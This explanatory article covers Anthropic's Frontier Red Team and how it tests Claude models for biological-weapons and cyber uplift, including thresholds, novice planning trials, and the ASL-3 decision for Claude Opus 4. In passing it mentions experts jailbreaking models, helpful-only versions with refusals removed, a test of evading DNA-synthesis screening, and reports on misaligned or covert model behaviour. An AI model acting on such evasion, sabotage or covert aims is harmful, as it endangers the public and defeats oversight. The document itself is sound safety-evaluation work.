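# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and its testing of Claude for biological and cyber risk

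## What is the Frontier Red Team, and what is it looking for?

The Frontier Red Team is a research group at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. It tests whether those models could help cause a catastrophe, chiefly through biological weapons, cyberattacks, or acting for long periods without human supervision. In security work, a red team attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, and "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The group's basic tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm.

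The team's leader is Logan Graham, a machine-learning researcher who advised the British prime minister on technology until July 2022. His CV, lodged with the US Congress, lists him as head of the team from November 2022. That is probably when he joined Anthropic, before there was much of a team to lead. In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported on a trial project in biology and said the company was still "building up" a research team for such work. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a later statement by the company, described a former UK government official as "launching a new research team", which fits Graham. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) still named him as the team's leader in July 2026.

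Anthropic asks the team to find dangerous abilities early. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, describes the mission as learning whether models have "critical, advanced capabilities" and helping the world prepare. His questions range from whether models can design bioweapons to whether they can build a business or fly a drone. A job posting from the same year, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, includes the phrase "see the frontier before we get there". Early notice matters because protections take time to build. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports "early warning" signs in biology and hacking, but judges that the company's models did not yet substantially raise national security risks. It says Anthropic was investing in stricter protections before they were needed. It also argues that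 the testing helped the company move "faster, not slower", because plans and limits set in advance let it proceed with confidence.

The team also publishes what it finds, which the news digest 1440 singles out as unusual among red teams. On its blog, it shares findings with policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers in informal updates like those from Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams. In one 2026 report, the team analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity (IT-Online, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*, 2026). The team is less open about biology. In 2023 Anthropic shared its general conclusions but withheld the details as "highly sensitive", so outsiders have less to check.

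### Misuse, misalignment and uplift

The Frontier Red Team's biology and hacking tests are mostly about misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Misalignment is a separate risk, in which the model itself behaves in ways, or pursues aims, that its developer did not intend. Anthropic covers the two risks in separate documents and chapters. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) estimated the catastrophic risk from "misaligned actions" by Claude Opus 4. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that a laboratory publishes with a model, listed an alignment assessment separately from the tests that Anthropic's safety policy required (Anthropic, 2025).

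Testers also distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, and they measure the two differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports both. In a test of tendency, the model acted as an agent in coding and computer-use tasks and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. To measure ability, Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version, one without the usual trained refusals, could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. This version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Refusals would have made the test understate the model's ability, because a refusal scores as a failure even when the model could have done the task, and a user who later finds a way around the refusals will get the full performance.

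The distinctions are less clear for a model that acts on its own. A model with bad aims but little skill poses a small threat, so evidence about ability also matters when assessing misalignment. The first claim in the misalignment argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic had expected a connection like this in 2023, when it wrote that the methods it was developing for biology would probably also work for slower-moving risks such as deception. But ability alone does not establish danger, and Anthropic has since advised developers to measure whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely, as well as what the model can do, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

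For misuse, the important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the best easily available alternative, usually the internet. A chatbot's answers may sound alarming but provide no uplift if any search engine returns the same information. An uplift trial measures the difference in a controlled experiment by giving only some participants the model. In 2023, Anthropic identified the comparison with a search engine as an experiment to repeat with each generation of models.

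### Thresholds and rule-out tests

Test results helped determine which protections Anthropic applied to its models under its published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). As of 2025, the policy set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which Anthropic had to strengthen its protections, and graded those protections as AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the usual grade for Claude models at the time, and ASL-3 was stricter. According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, the ASL-3 concern was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, acquire and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The ASL-4 concern was help for sophisticated state-level actors.

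It is hard to show directly that a model has crossed such a threshold, because no one would let volunteers build a weapon as a test. Anthropic therefore relied on rule-out tests, which aim to show that a model is still below the threshold. Rule-in tests aim to show that a model has crossed it.

Suppose a building manager wants to know whether a chatbot could talk an untrained person through picking the lock on her storeroom. She writes ten questions about the lock, reasoning that any chatbot able to guide a beginner would answer at least eight. The chatbot answers three, so she can stop worrying for now, because it lacks knowledge the job requires. The next year's chatbot answers nine. It has "failed" the rule-out test, meaning the test no longer rules it out, but she still doesn't know whether it can get a beginner through the door. It might have the facts but give muddled directions, or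 the beginner might lack a feel for the pick that written directions can't convey. To find out, she would need something like an uplift trial, in which some beginners have the chatbot and others have only the internet, each tries to open a copy of the lock, and she counts how many in each group succeed.

A low score on a test of a necessary skill suggests that a model isn't dangerous, but a high score leaves the question open. Anthropic was in this position when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It wrote that it could no longer clearly rule out the ASL-3 risks but had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold. It applied the stricter protections anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the reasoning in *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release: "What matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in." That is a sound rule for a cautious developer, but once models do well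 on the easy tests, those tests no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. The developer must then build harder tests or rely on judgement.

A low score rules a model out as dangerous only if the testers got its best performance. Trying to get that performance is called elicitation, and it involves prompting, tools and repeated attempts. In 2023 Anthropic said this took more than 100 hours for subject experts and language-model experts working closely with a model in one field, partly because the experts may have to learn to "jailbreak" it, or talk it past its safeguards. The team's biosecurity notice mentions training a model further to see whether it becomes superhuman on a given test. Heaton wrote of building software to "squeeze the best possible performance from models". Graham's CV gives his responsibility as "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities",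 and the enhancing is part of the measurement. But testers can't be certain they have found a model's best performance, and somebody with a better tool may do more with the same model six months later. That is a reason to set the line for a rule-out test well below the level that would be dangerous.

Since February 2026, the policy has put less emphasis on such two-way verdicts and more on overall risk assessments, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of part of a later system card.

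### Why biology and hacking came first

Anthropic chose these subjects partly for practical reasons. In July 2023 it joined commitments at the White House to test its systems for risks "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity". In its post a few days later, it argued that governments already understood national security and had experts who could help define the threats and build the tests. The main reason to test for hacking is that a model that writes and runs code can carry out parts of an attack itself.

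The path from a chatbot to a biological weapon is much longer. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains why the company cares about it. The post takes up a sceptic's questions. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind Claude, are generalists rather than systems built for biology like AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, so why should a developer worry about this threat ahead of all others?

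Anthropic gave two reasons for singling out biology. First, a successful attack could be unusually severe, because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, unlike the effects of most weapons. Second, the scarcity of materials and equipment used to act as a passive defence, but they have become easier to get. DNA synthesis costs less than it did, suppliers sell standardised kits, and ordinary laboratory equipment is easy to obtain.

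Anthropic argued that chatbots matter because people who once looked for weapons manuals on paper moved to the internet and will move on to AI. Unlike a website, a good enough model can help a reader who gets stuck, by separating reliable information from misleading information and responding to the reader's specific problem. A model doesn't need to specialise in biology to know it, because its training data includes scientific papers. Anthropic reported that its models were approaching, and sometimes exceeding, expert scores on several tests of relevant knowledge, but acknowledged that they could not do science on their own at an expert's level.

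The potential severity of a biological attack justifies attention even at low odds, and Anthropic itself places the subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". That severity doesn't depend on AI, but AI matters more as material barriers fall. If equipment and supplies are easier to get, know-how makes up more of what stands in an attacker's way, and a chatbot can provide know-how. The argument is therefore most open to challenge on tacit knowledge, the bench skills that scientists pick up by practice and seldom write down. If lacking those skills is enough to stop any novice, better written advice changes little, and Anthropic accepted that it would then worry less. It also pointed out that every safety framework from a frontier laboratory mentions biological risk. This agreement is weaker than independent evidence because the companies face the same questions and read each other's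 policies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude. It included five cases of use that could support the development of biological weapons, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026). Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes one in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be hosted by a military research institute, would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also lead to vaccines. The case shows that people do ask chatbots for help with dual-use biology. However, it provides little evidence about the scenario behind the 2025 tests, which concerned novices, because the applicants appear to have been trained researchers.

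### Who tests, who blocks, and who runs the biology tests now

Anthropic has other teams whose work sounds similar. Its Safeguards team watches for misuse on the company's platforms and acts against it. In a 2025 hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the team sought engineers for its classifiers and probes, which automatically check every conversation with Claude Opus. The alignment researchers study how to keep future models "helpful, honest, and harmless", according to *Frontier Red Team*, the Frontier Red Team's page on Anthropic's website. One alignment group also uses the term "red-team" for its work. It tests Anthropic's own alignment techniques and evaluations, as its founder explained in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, rather than what Claude can do in biology or hacking.

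The boundary between the Frontier Red Team and Safeguards has shifted. In February 2025, Heaton described small sub-teams for autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity inside the Frontier Red Team, along with engineers who designed and ran the evaluations for the RSP. By that summer, both teams were recruiting for biology. The Frontier Red Team wanted someone to design new CBRN evaluations. According to Anthropic's job posting *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)*, Safeguards wanted someone to build systems for measuring uplift in biology and chemistry, and was already testing uplift with government laboratories and private companies. In late 2025, the Frontier Red Team's blog still listed its subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems.

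In 2026 Anthropic stopped including biosecurity in its description of the team. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a job posting from that spring, gives the year's focus as self-improving and highly autonomous systems, especially those with "cyberphysical capabilities". By November 2026 the team's page listed cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. The team's mission now includes "prototyping defenses" as well as producing evidence of risk, and its latest posts were about cryptography, proving software secure, and a free scanner for vulnerabilities in open-source code.

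Safeguards appears to run the biology tests now. In a September 2026 job notice, *Research Manager, Biological Safety*, Anthropic sought a manager in Safeguards for the scientists who "design and run capability evaluations against frontier models". The manager turns the results into recommendations about release. The same team trains the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. That should help the classifiers address the risks the tests find, but it also means the manager judges the team's own product. The evidence for the move is job notices, which describe what a company wants from a new hire and may not match the daily division of work. The Frontier Red Team may also still have some part in biology, since "national security" is broad enough to include it.

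## How does it test whether Claude could help someone make a biological weapon?

Anthropic's biology tests began with a six-month pilot in the first half of 2023. The company and outside specialists first defined what would count as dangerous: which information mattered, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurately and how often a model would have to supply it. A single alarming paragraph was not very significant, because causing harm usually takes many accurate pieces of information that fit together. Biosecurity experts then spent more than 150 hours with a Claude model, using a private interface without the monitoring and enforcement that covered the public product. They learned to jailbreak the model and judged how much it could help someone design or acquire a weapon. Anthropic also developed numerical tests to repeat on later models.

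Anthropic reported that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were rare in most areas but frequent in some. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to improve them further. It concluded that a model without protections could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could help them do some tasks they couldn't do before. Both effects were probably small in 2023, but Anthropic thought they could become a real danger within two to three years. It based that forecast on expert judgement because it had planned, but not yet run, a controlled comparison with a search engine.

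Anthropic also identified two possible protections through the pilot and had added both to its public model by the time it published the findings. Changes to training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. Classifier-based filters made it harder for a user to collect the full series of expert-level answers that an attack would need. Neither protection helps with other developers' models. Anthropic warned that attackers might adapt openly available models instead, if those became capable enough.

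By 2025 Anthropic was using several kinds of biology test side by side. It ran no chemical or nuclear tests itself and relied on government partners for those. For the biology tests, it gave the model search and specialist software when the task needed them, studied the failures, and rewrote the prompts to fix them. It also tested versions saved at different points in training and gave its decision-makers the highest score from any version. Where it could, it used a helpful-only model, which has its refusals removed. That does not guarantee the best performance, since on one virology task the finished Claude 4 models scored higher than their helpful-only versions.

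### Multiple-choice tests and how they wore out

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built it, and the major AI companies share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each question has text, an image and several statements that may be true or false. In the version Anthropic uses, a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

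Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on the test, even though they answered questions in their own specialities. Much of this is due to the scoring, which counts a question as right only if every statement in it is judged correctly. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get a five-statement question right only about 22% of the time. A model that beats the experts may therefore be somewhat more reliable on each statement, without knowing anything that they don't.

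LAB-Bench is a public test from FutureHouse, a research organisation that applies AI to science. Anthropic used the four parts closest to expert laboratory skill. They cover reading scientific figures, finding errors in altered protocols, working with DNA and protein sequences, and planning cloning work. Anthropic set its threshold at human-level performance on all four parts.

Both tests soon became saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to rule out danger. According to Anthropic, Claude went from below the virology experts to comfortably above them within a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, beat the human baseline on cloning and came close on protocols and sequences, but it remained worse than experts at reading figures and so did not meet Anthropic's threshold of human-level performance on all four parts. Anthropic nevertheless declared LAB-Bench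 saturated in the model's system card. That was the cautious choice, because a user can describe a figure in words to a model that reads figures poorly.

A test that is saturated in this sense can still show that models are improving. On the VCT, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, according to hugobowne's notes on the later system card. Both scores are more than twice the expert average but leave room for improvement.

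### Open questions and long tasks

Staff at Deloitte, the consulting firm, wrote 33 open-ended questions about biological weapons. In the summer of 2024, three groups answered them: novices with science or engineering degrees, intermediates with degrees in the field, and experts with doctorates in it. The Claude model being tested answers the same questions, and outside experts grade its answers by hand, using a separate marking guide for each question. The model's score stands in for the score of a novice who has its help. Anthropic would consider the threshold reached if the model matched or beat the expert group on at least 27 of the 33 questions.

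Open questions are harder to pass by recognising a familiar answer, but their grading is less consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts on 17 questions according to its system card, and on 18 according to the Claude Opus 4 system card, published three months later. The difference doesn't matter here because both scores are far below the threshold of 27, but it would matter for a model that scored 26. Anthropic describes the scoring as unreliable.

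The long virology tasks test whether a model can carry out a job rather than only answer questions about it. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific contractor. The model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps to plan how to obtain a pathogen and to write the laboratory protocols. The version for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 13 subtasks, and a model had to complete all of them to succeed fully. A score below 50% would rule out the model having crossed the ASL-3 threshold, while a score above 80% would count as evidence that it had. A score in between calls for more testing. Even a high score would not show that a novice could use the result.

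For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic counted the best of five attempts on one of these tasks, which makes sense if an attacker can tell which attempt is best. On another SecureBio test, about creative engineering of harmless organisms, Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was correct. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on that test but reached 0.81 when the graders counted its best answer out of 30.

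The creative biology test is one of a smaller set of tests for the higher ASL-4 threshold. It has no firm pass mark, but SecureBio's researchers guessed that human experts would score about 10%. Faculty, a British AI company, helped build six computational tasks about analysing and engineering pathogens. On some of these, a model could score highly by finding or remembering published answers instead of doing the analysis. A bioengineering and biosecurity expert also spent two days questioning Claude about novel weapons.

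Another SecureBio test measures whether a model can design a DNA order that would both work and escape the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous sequences. The models Anthropic tested for the May 2025 system card could do one or the other, but not both.

### Experts and novices

Anthropic also asks biodefence experts to talk to the model at length. Deloitte's specialists spent three days testing different scenarios on both the ordinary model and one without safeguards. They then assessed, without a numerical threshold, whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk. Experts can follow up a suspicious answer and notice a fatal error that someone using a marking guide would miss. But they can't easily show what a novice would do with a bad answer, because they already know what a good one looks like.

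In the Claude 4 version of its acquisition-planning trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 novices up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants could use any software but received no coaching in it. They were supplied by Sepal AI and Mercor, two companies that recruit people for AI data work. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps, and the results also include the number of critical failures, which are errors that would stop a plan from working.

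Few other developers ran similar trials. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI companies and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the average score of the group with Claude by that of the internet group. Its threat analysis treated uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and uplift of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. The internet groups averaged about 25%, so no group could have reached 5 times, since even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have produced uplift of only 4 times. Before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials, Anthropic also registered an average score of 80% as a sign of ASL-3 ability. With an internet group at 25%, the 2.8 limit corresponds to an average of 70%. In practice, then, an average below 70% or above 80% gave Anthropic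 a clear result, and one in between was uncertain.

### Why no single test decides

These tests can give different results for the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat virologists on the VCT, but gave better answers than experts on only about half of Deloitte's open questions. Anthropic expects uneven results because making a weapon takes many steps that are hard in different ways. It studies several of the likely bottlenecks and estimates how often a person would complete the whole process with and without the model.

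A simple calculation shows why the bottlenecks matter. Suppose an amateur wants to build a reflecting telescope. She must grind the mirror, coat it, and align the parts, and if she fails at any stage, she won't have a working telescope. The table lists made-up chances that she succeeds at each stage, with books alone and with three kinds of help. Multiplying the chances in each row gives her overall chance of success.

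| Help | Grinding | Coating | Aligning | Whole telescope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books only | 5% | 80% | 50% | 2% |
| Advice on coating | 5% | 100% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Advice on grinding | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Perfect advice on everything except grinding | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Advice on grinding raises her chance of success at that stage by only 15 percentage points, but it quadruples her overall chance. Perfect advice on both other stages would multiply her overall chance by 2.5.

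The same example shows a weakness in the uplift ratio. Simply averaging her marks for the three stages would give 45% with books alone and 50% with advice on grinding, a measured uplift of 1.1 times, even though her real chance of success had gone up fourfold. A rubric can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the hard steps, and counting critical failures also helps. Anthropic considers it conservative to apply its real-world limits to a written trial, because a plan leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. That is reasonable if help with a written plan is much less useful in the lab, but an average can also hide a large gain at the step that matters most.

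Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test scores, but says it is unsure how well the scores translate into uplift. It is also unsure how much laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge. Most of the experts it surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, though some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated. The telescope calculation gives the amateur only one attempt. If she tried grinding ten times, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, she would succeed at least once about 40% of the time without any adviser. An estimate for a weapon therefore depends on how many times an attacker can fail and try again, which a test of Claude can't measure.

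Anthropic still withholds some of its biology thresholds and results from the public, but it gives the complete assessment to its outside testing partners.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the ten-day delay

In early 2024, the new Claude 3 models still scored below the virology experts. A year later, the knowledge tests were no longer very reassuring, and the judgement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet depended on the longer tests. The model scored 69.7% on the long virology task under the strictest scoring method. That was too high to rule out that it had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but not high enough to show that it had.

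Anthropic ran the planning trial with two groups, giving them 12 hours over two days. Among participants recruited through Sepal AI, the average score rose from 24% without a model to 50% with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among Anthropic's own employees, it rose from 27% to 57%. Uplift was about 2.1 times in both groups, below the 2.8 limit. The employees probably knew how to use Claude better than most novices, so their result is a useful check against underestimating the model.

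One employee scored 91%, but no participant in either set produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. Even the best plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. The outside experts similarly found that the model showed more knowledge of parts of the process than its predecessor, but still made errors that would have prevented success.

These figures are uncertain. Deloitte later revised its rubric, and under the new version the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 2.1 to 1.53 times. That moved the model further from the limit, but the size of the change shows how much the result depends on what graders choose to reward. The groups were also small, and the margins Anthropic reported around the averages were about 20 points with Claude, compared with 9 without it.

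The verdict was also less obvious before the release than the published averages suggest. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, summarised an account in *The Most Disruptive Company in the World*, a March 2026 article listed on the page of TIME's Harry Booth. According to Hvylya, five members of the Frontier Red Team were at a conference in Santa Clara in February 2025 when they received the results of a controlled trial, which indicated that the coming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. The team spent hours on the data without settling whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days. The trial was probably the planning trial, the only controlled experiment with people among the biology tests in the model's system card.

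The ten-day delay shows that a worrying result could hold up a release at Anthropic. Ten days is long enough to recheck grading and reread plans but too short to design and run a much larger trial, which suggests that the decision was based on a closer reading of evidence that was still limited.

Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold and released it under ASL-2. Given the middling score on the virology task, the planning trial is better evidence that the model was below the threshold than that it was far from it. Anthropic also prepared for the threshold being close by speeding up work on classifiers aimed at dangerous biology, and it said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 protections.

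## Why was Claude Opus 4 released under ASL-3 protections?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's tests could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold for help with biological weapons, but they didn't show that the model had crossed it. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

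Anthropic began work on the protections before it had test results for Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give its next most advanced model the stricter protections, even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed them. It wanted them ready before its policy required them and expected to spend time correcting the first version. The tests of Opus 4 therefore only had to determine whether Anthropic could still have justified ASL-2.

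### What the tests found

The table compares the two new models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the tests that mattered most to the decision. Anthropic published these results with the release.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, average score (internet group: 25% ± 13) | Not given | 42% ± 11 | 63% ± 13 | See next row |
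| Planning trial, uplift | 1.53× (new rubric) | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in |
| Virology task 2, five attempts | Below Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 | Same as task 1 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
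| Judgement of Deloitte's specialists | Point of comparison | Similar to 3.7 Sonnet | Substantially more risk at some steps | No fixed threshold |

In the planning trial, Opus 4 helped novices far more than Sonnet 4 did. Its uplift was below the 2.8 limit, and every participant made at least one critical error, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

Anthropic had set a score above 0.80 on the virology tasks as evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Opus 4 scored above 0.80 on the first task and below it on the second. Anthropic wrote that the two results increased its concern, but it did not treat the higher score as proof that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

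Most of the improvement over earlier models came from designing sequences rather than writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published that August with Claude Opus 4.1, gives separate scores for the two parts. Opus 4 did better on design than on protocols in both tasks, scoring 0.98 and 0.85 in the first and 0.91 and 0.79 in the second. Multiplying the two scores gives almost exactly the overall score for each task, so a model apparently has to do both parts well.

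Sonnet 4 is the less comfortable case here. It scored above 0.50 on both virology tasks, so neither one ruled out ASL-3 for it. Anthropic's own scheme called for more testing of a model in that range. Yet the company described Sonnet 4's improvements as ones that "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is stronger than these scores support. (They are not comparable with the 69.7% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored in February, since that model did worse than Sonnet 4 on the May versions of the tasks.)

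The results on the weapons questions were more reassuring. Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 and got one fewer question right than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gap too small to mean much. The public tests didn't help distinguish the models. All three beat the expert average on the virology test, and Opus 4 reached human level on three of the four LAB-Bench parts but scored well below it on the fourth, which tests reading figures.

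Expert opinion probably had a large influence on the decision. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps towards a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. But Anthropic didn't name these testers or explain what had changed, so readers can't judge how seriously to take the remark.

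### How close was 2.53 to 2.8?

The planning trial was small, and a rough calculation (not Anthropic's) shows how much that matters. Anthropic didn't define the "±" after each average. It could be a standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores varied, or a standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is.

Suppose each group had nine people and the "±" is a standard deviation. The standard error of each average is then 13 divided by the square root of 9, or about 4.3 points. To get the error of the ratio, take each group's error as a fraction of its average, square the two fractions, add them and take the square root:

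√((4.3 ÷ 63)² + (4.3 ÷ 25)²) ≈ 0.19

The standard error of the uplift is about 0.5 (0.19 × 2.53), or about 1.4 if the "±" was already a standard error. The measured uplift of 2.53 was only 0.27 below the limit of 2.8, so in either case the true uplift could easily have been over the limit.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the internet group, because the ratio divides by that group's small average. If the group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been 2.8. One of its nine members scoring about 23 points lower would have been enough to cause that. The marking adds more uncertainty, since Deloitte's revised rubric had already changed the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 0.6, twice the distance between Opus 4 and the limit.

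By the same method, Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 has a standard error of about 0.3 on the first reading and about 1.0 on the second. The uplift is clearly below the limit on the first reading, but only about one standard error below it on the second. Anthropic had also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. It planned further testing and did not expect the results to change its decision. The case for keeping Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 therefore depended heavily on the specialists, who found the model similar to its predecessor.

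Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, pointed out that the upper limit of five times a 25% baseline is 125%. That would make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. It also hadn't published the marking rubric or explained where the 2.8 and 5 came from.

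Anthropic also expressed the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but didn't define the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the gain divided by the assisted group's score. By that definition, a fivefold uplift always equals 0.8, so the alternative would add nothing. If it meant the difference between the two groups' average scores, an assisted group would have to score an impossible 105% when the unassisted group scored 25%. It could also have meant an average score of 80%, the mark Anthropic had registered before its trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That score is achievable, and Opus 4's group fell 17 points short of it.

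The confusion didn't affect the choice of protections, because Opus 4's result was near the lower limit. But it makes the trial harder to use as proof of danger, since it may be impossible for any model to reach the upper limit.

### Why Anthropic didn't say that the model had crossed the threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force at the release allowed the company to keep a model under ASL-2 only if it could show that the model was "sufficiently far" below the threshold. The evidence also had to allow for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make later, such as better prompts, better tools or further training. If Anthropic couldn't make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

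A model can therefore be below the threshold and still need ASL-3. An uplift of 2.53 might accurately measure a model just under the threshold, but a slightly better way of using that model could put it over. According to the policy, a developer might be unable to rule out the risk for a long time, even while its models aren't demonstrably close to the threshold.

Anthropic called its decision "precautionary and provisional" and added in its announcement that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. This describes the evidence fairly, but it suggests the company had more freedom than it did. Once Anthropic accepted that it couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, its policy required at least ASL-3. It could still return to ASL-2 if later tests were reassuring.

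To say that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed evidence that is hard to collect. The policy defined the threshold by what people with basic scientific training, funding and up to a year could achieve with full access to the model, compared with online resources from 2023. The planning trial gave novices two days to write a document. Its results, together with one high virology score and a flat score on the weapons questions, don't establish what would happen over a year of real work.

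Anthropic said that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Adopting ASL-3 was cautious and also commercially convenient, because the company could release Opus 4 without waiting for an answer. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME more bluntly that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". His statement is consistent with Anthropic's formal position that it could not rule the danger out.

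### Ruling out ASL-4

The policy also required Anthropic to check that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4. By Anthropic's definition, a model would reach the threshold for that level if it could enable a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

The evidence here was more consistent. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on the creative biology test, close to the 0.41 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On four of the six computational tasks, all the models scored clearly low enough to rule out concern. The outside expert who questioned Opus 4 about novel weapons found some uplift in at least one place, but judged it about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

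Anthropic warned against relying too much on comparisons with the previous model. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a developer can pass an important threshold even though every comparison looks reassuring. Anthropic therefore treated the creative biology result as weak evidence, and the case against ASL-4 depended more on the computational tasks and the expert.

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely raised a different objection in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy didn't set out the ASL-4 protections. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied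 that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was nearing the next level, and that the new policy didn't specify them.

Both sides are partly right. Anthropic had added the ASL-4 threshold for weapons in March 2025, less than two months before the release, so it had a standard to test Opus 4 against. But it had not worked out what it would do if a model failed. That made little practical difference for Opus 4 if the tests were right that it was far from ASL-4. The larger complaint is about how much a voluntary promise means when the company that made it can revise it. Anthropic answered that its board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to account. According to Lovely, Anthropic's main version history did not flag the removal of the 2023 promise, though a marked-up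 copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it.

### Who decided

The Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote the main report on its capabilities. Under the policy, though, the final decision belonged to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

The team compiled a report of all the scores from every version of each model tested during training. The Alignment Stress-Testing team then independently reviewed and criticised it. The report and the review went to the two decision-makers, who also had advice from outside experts. The policy required them to share their decision, the report and the feedback with the board and the Trust before going ahead.

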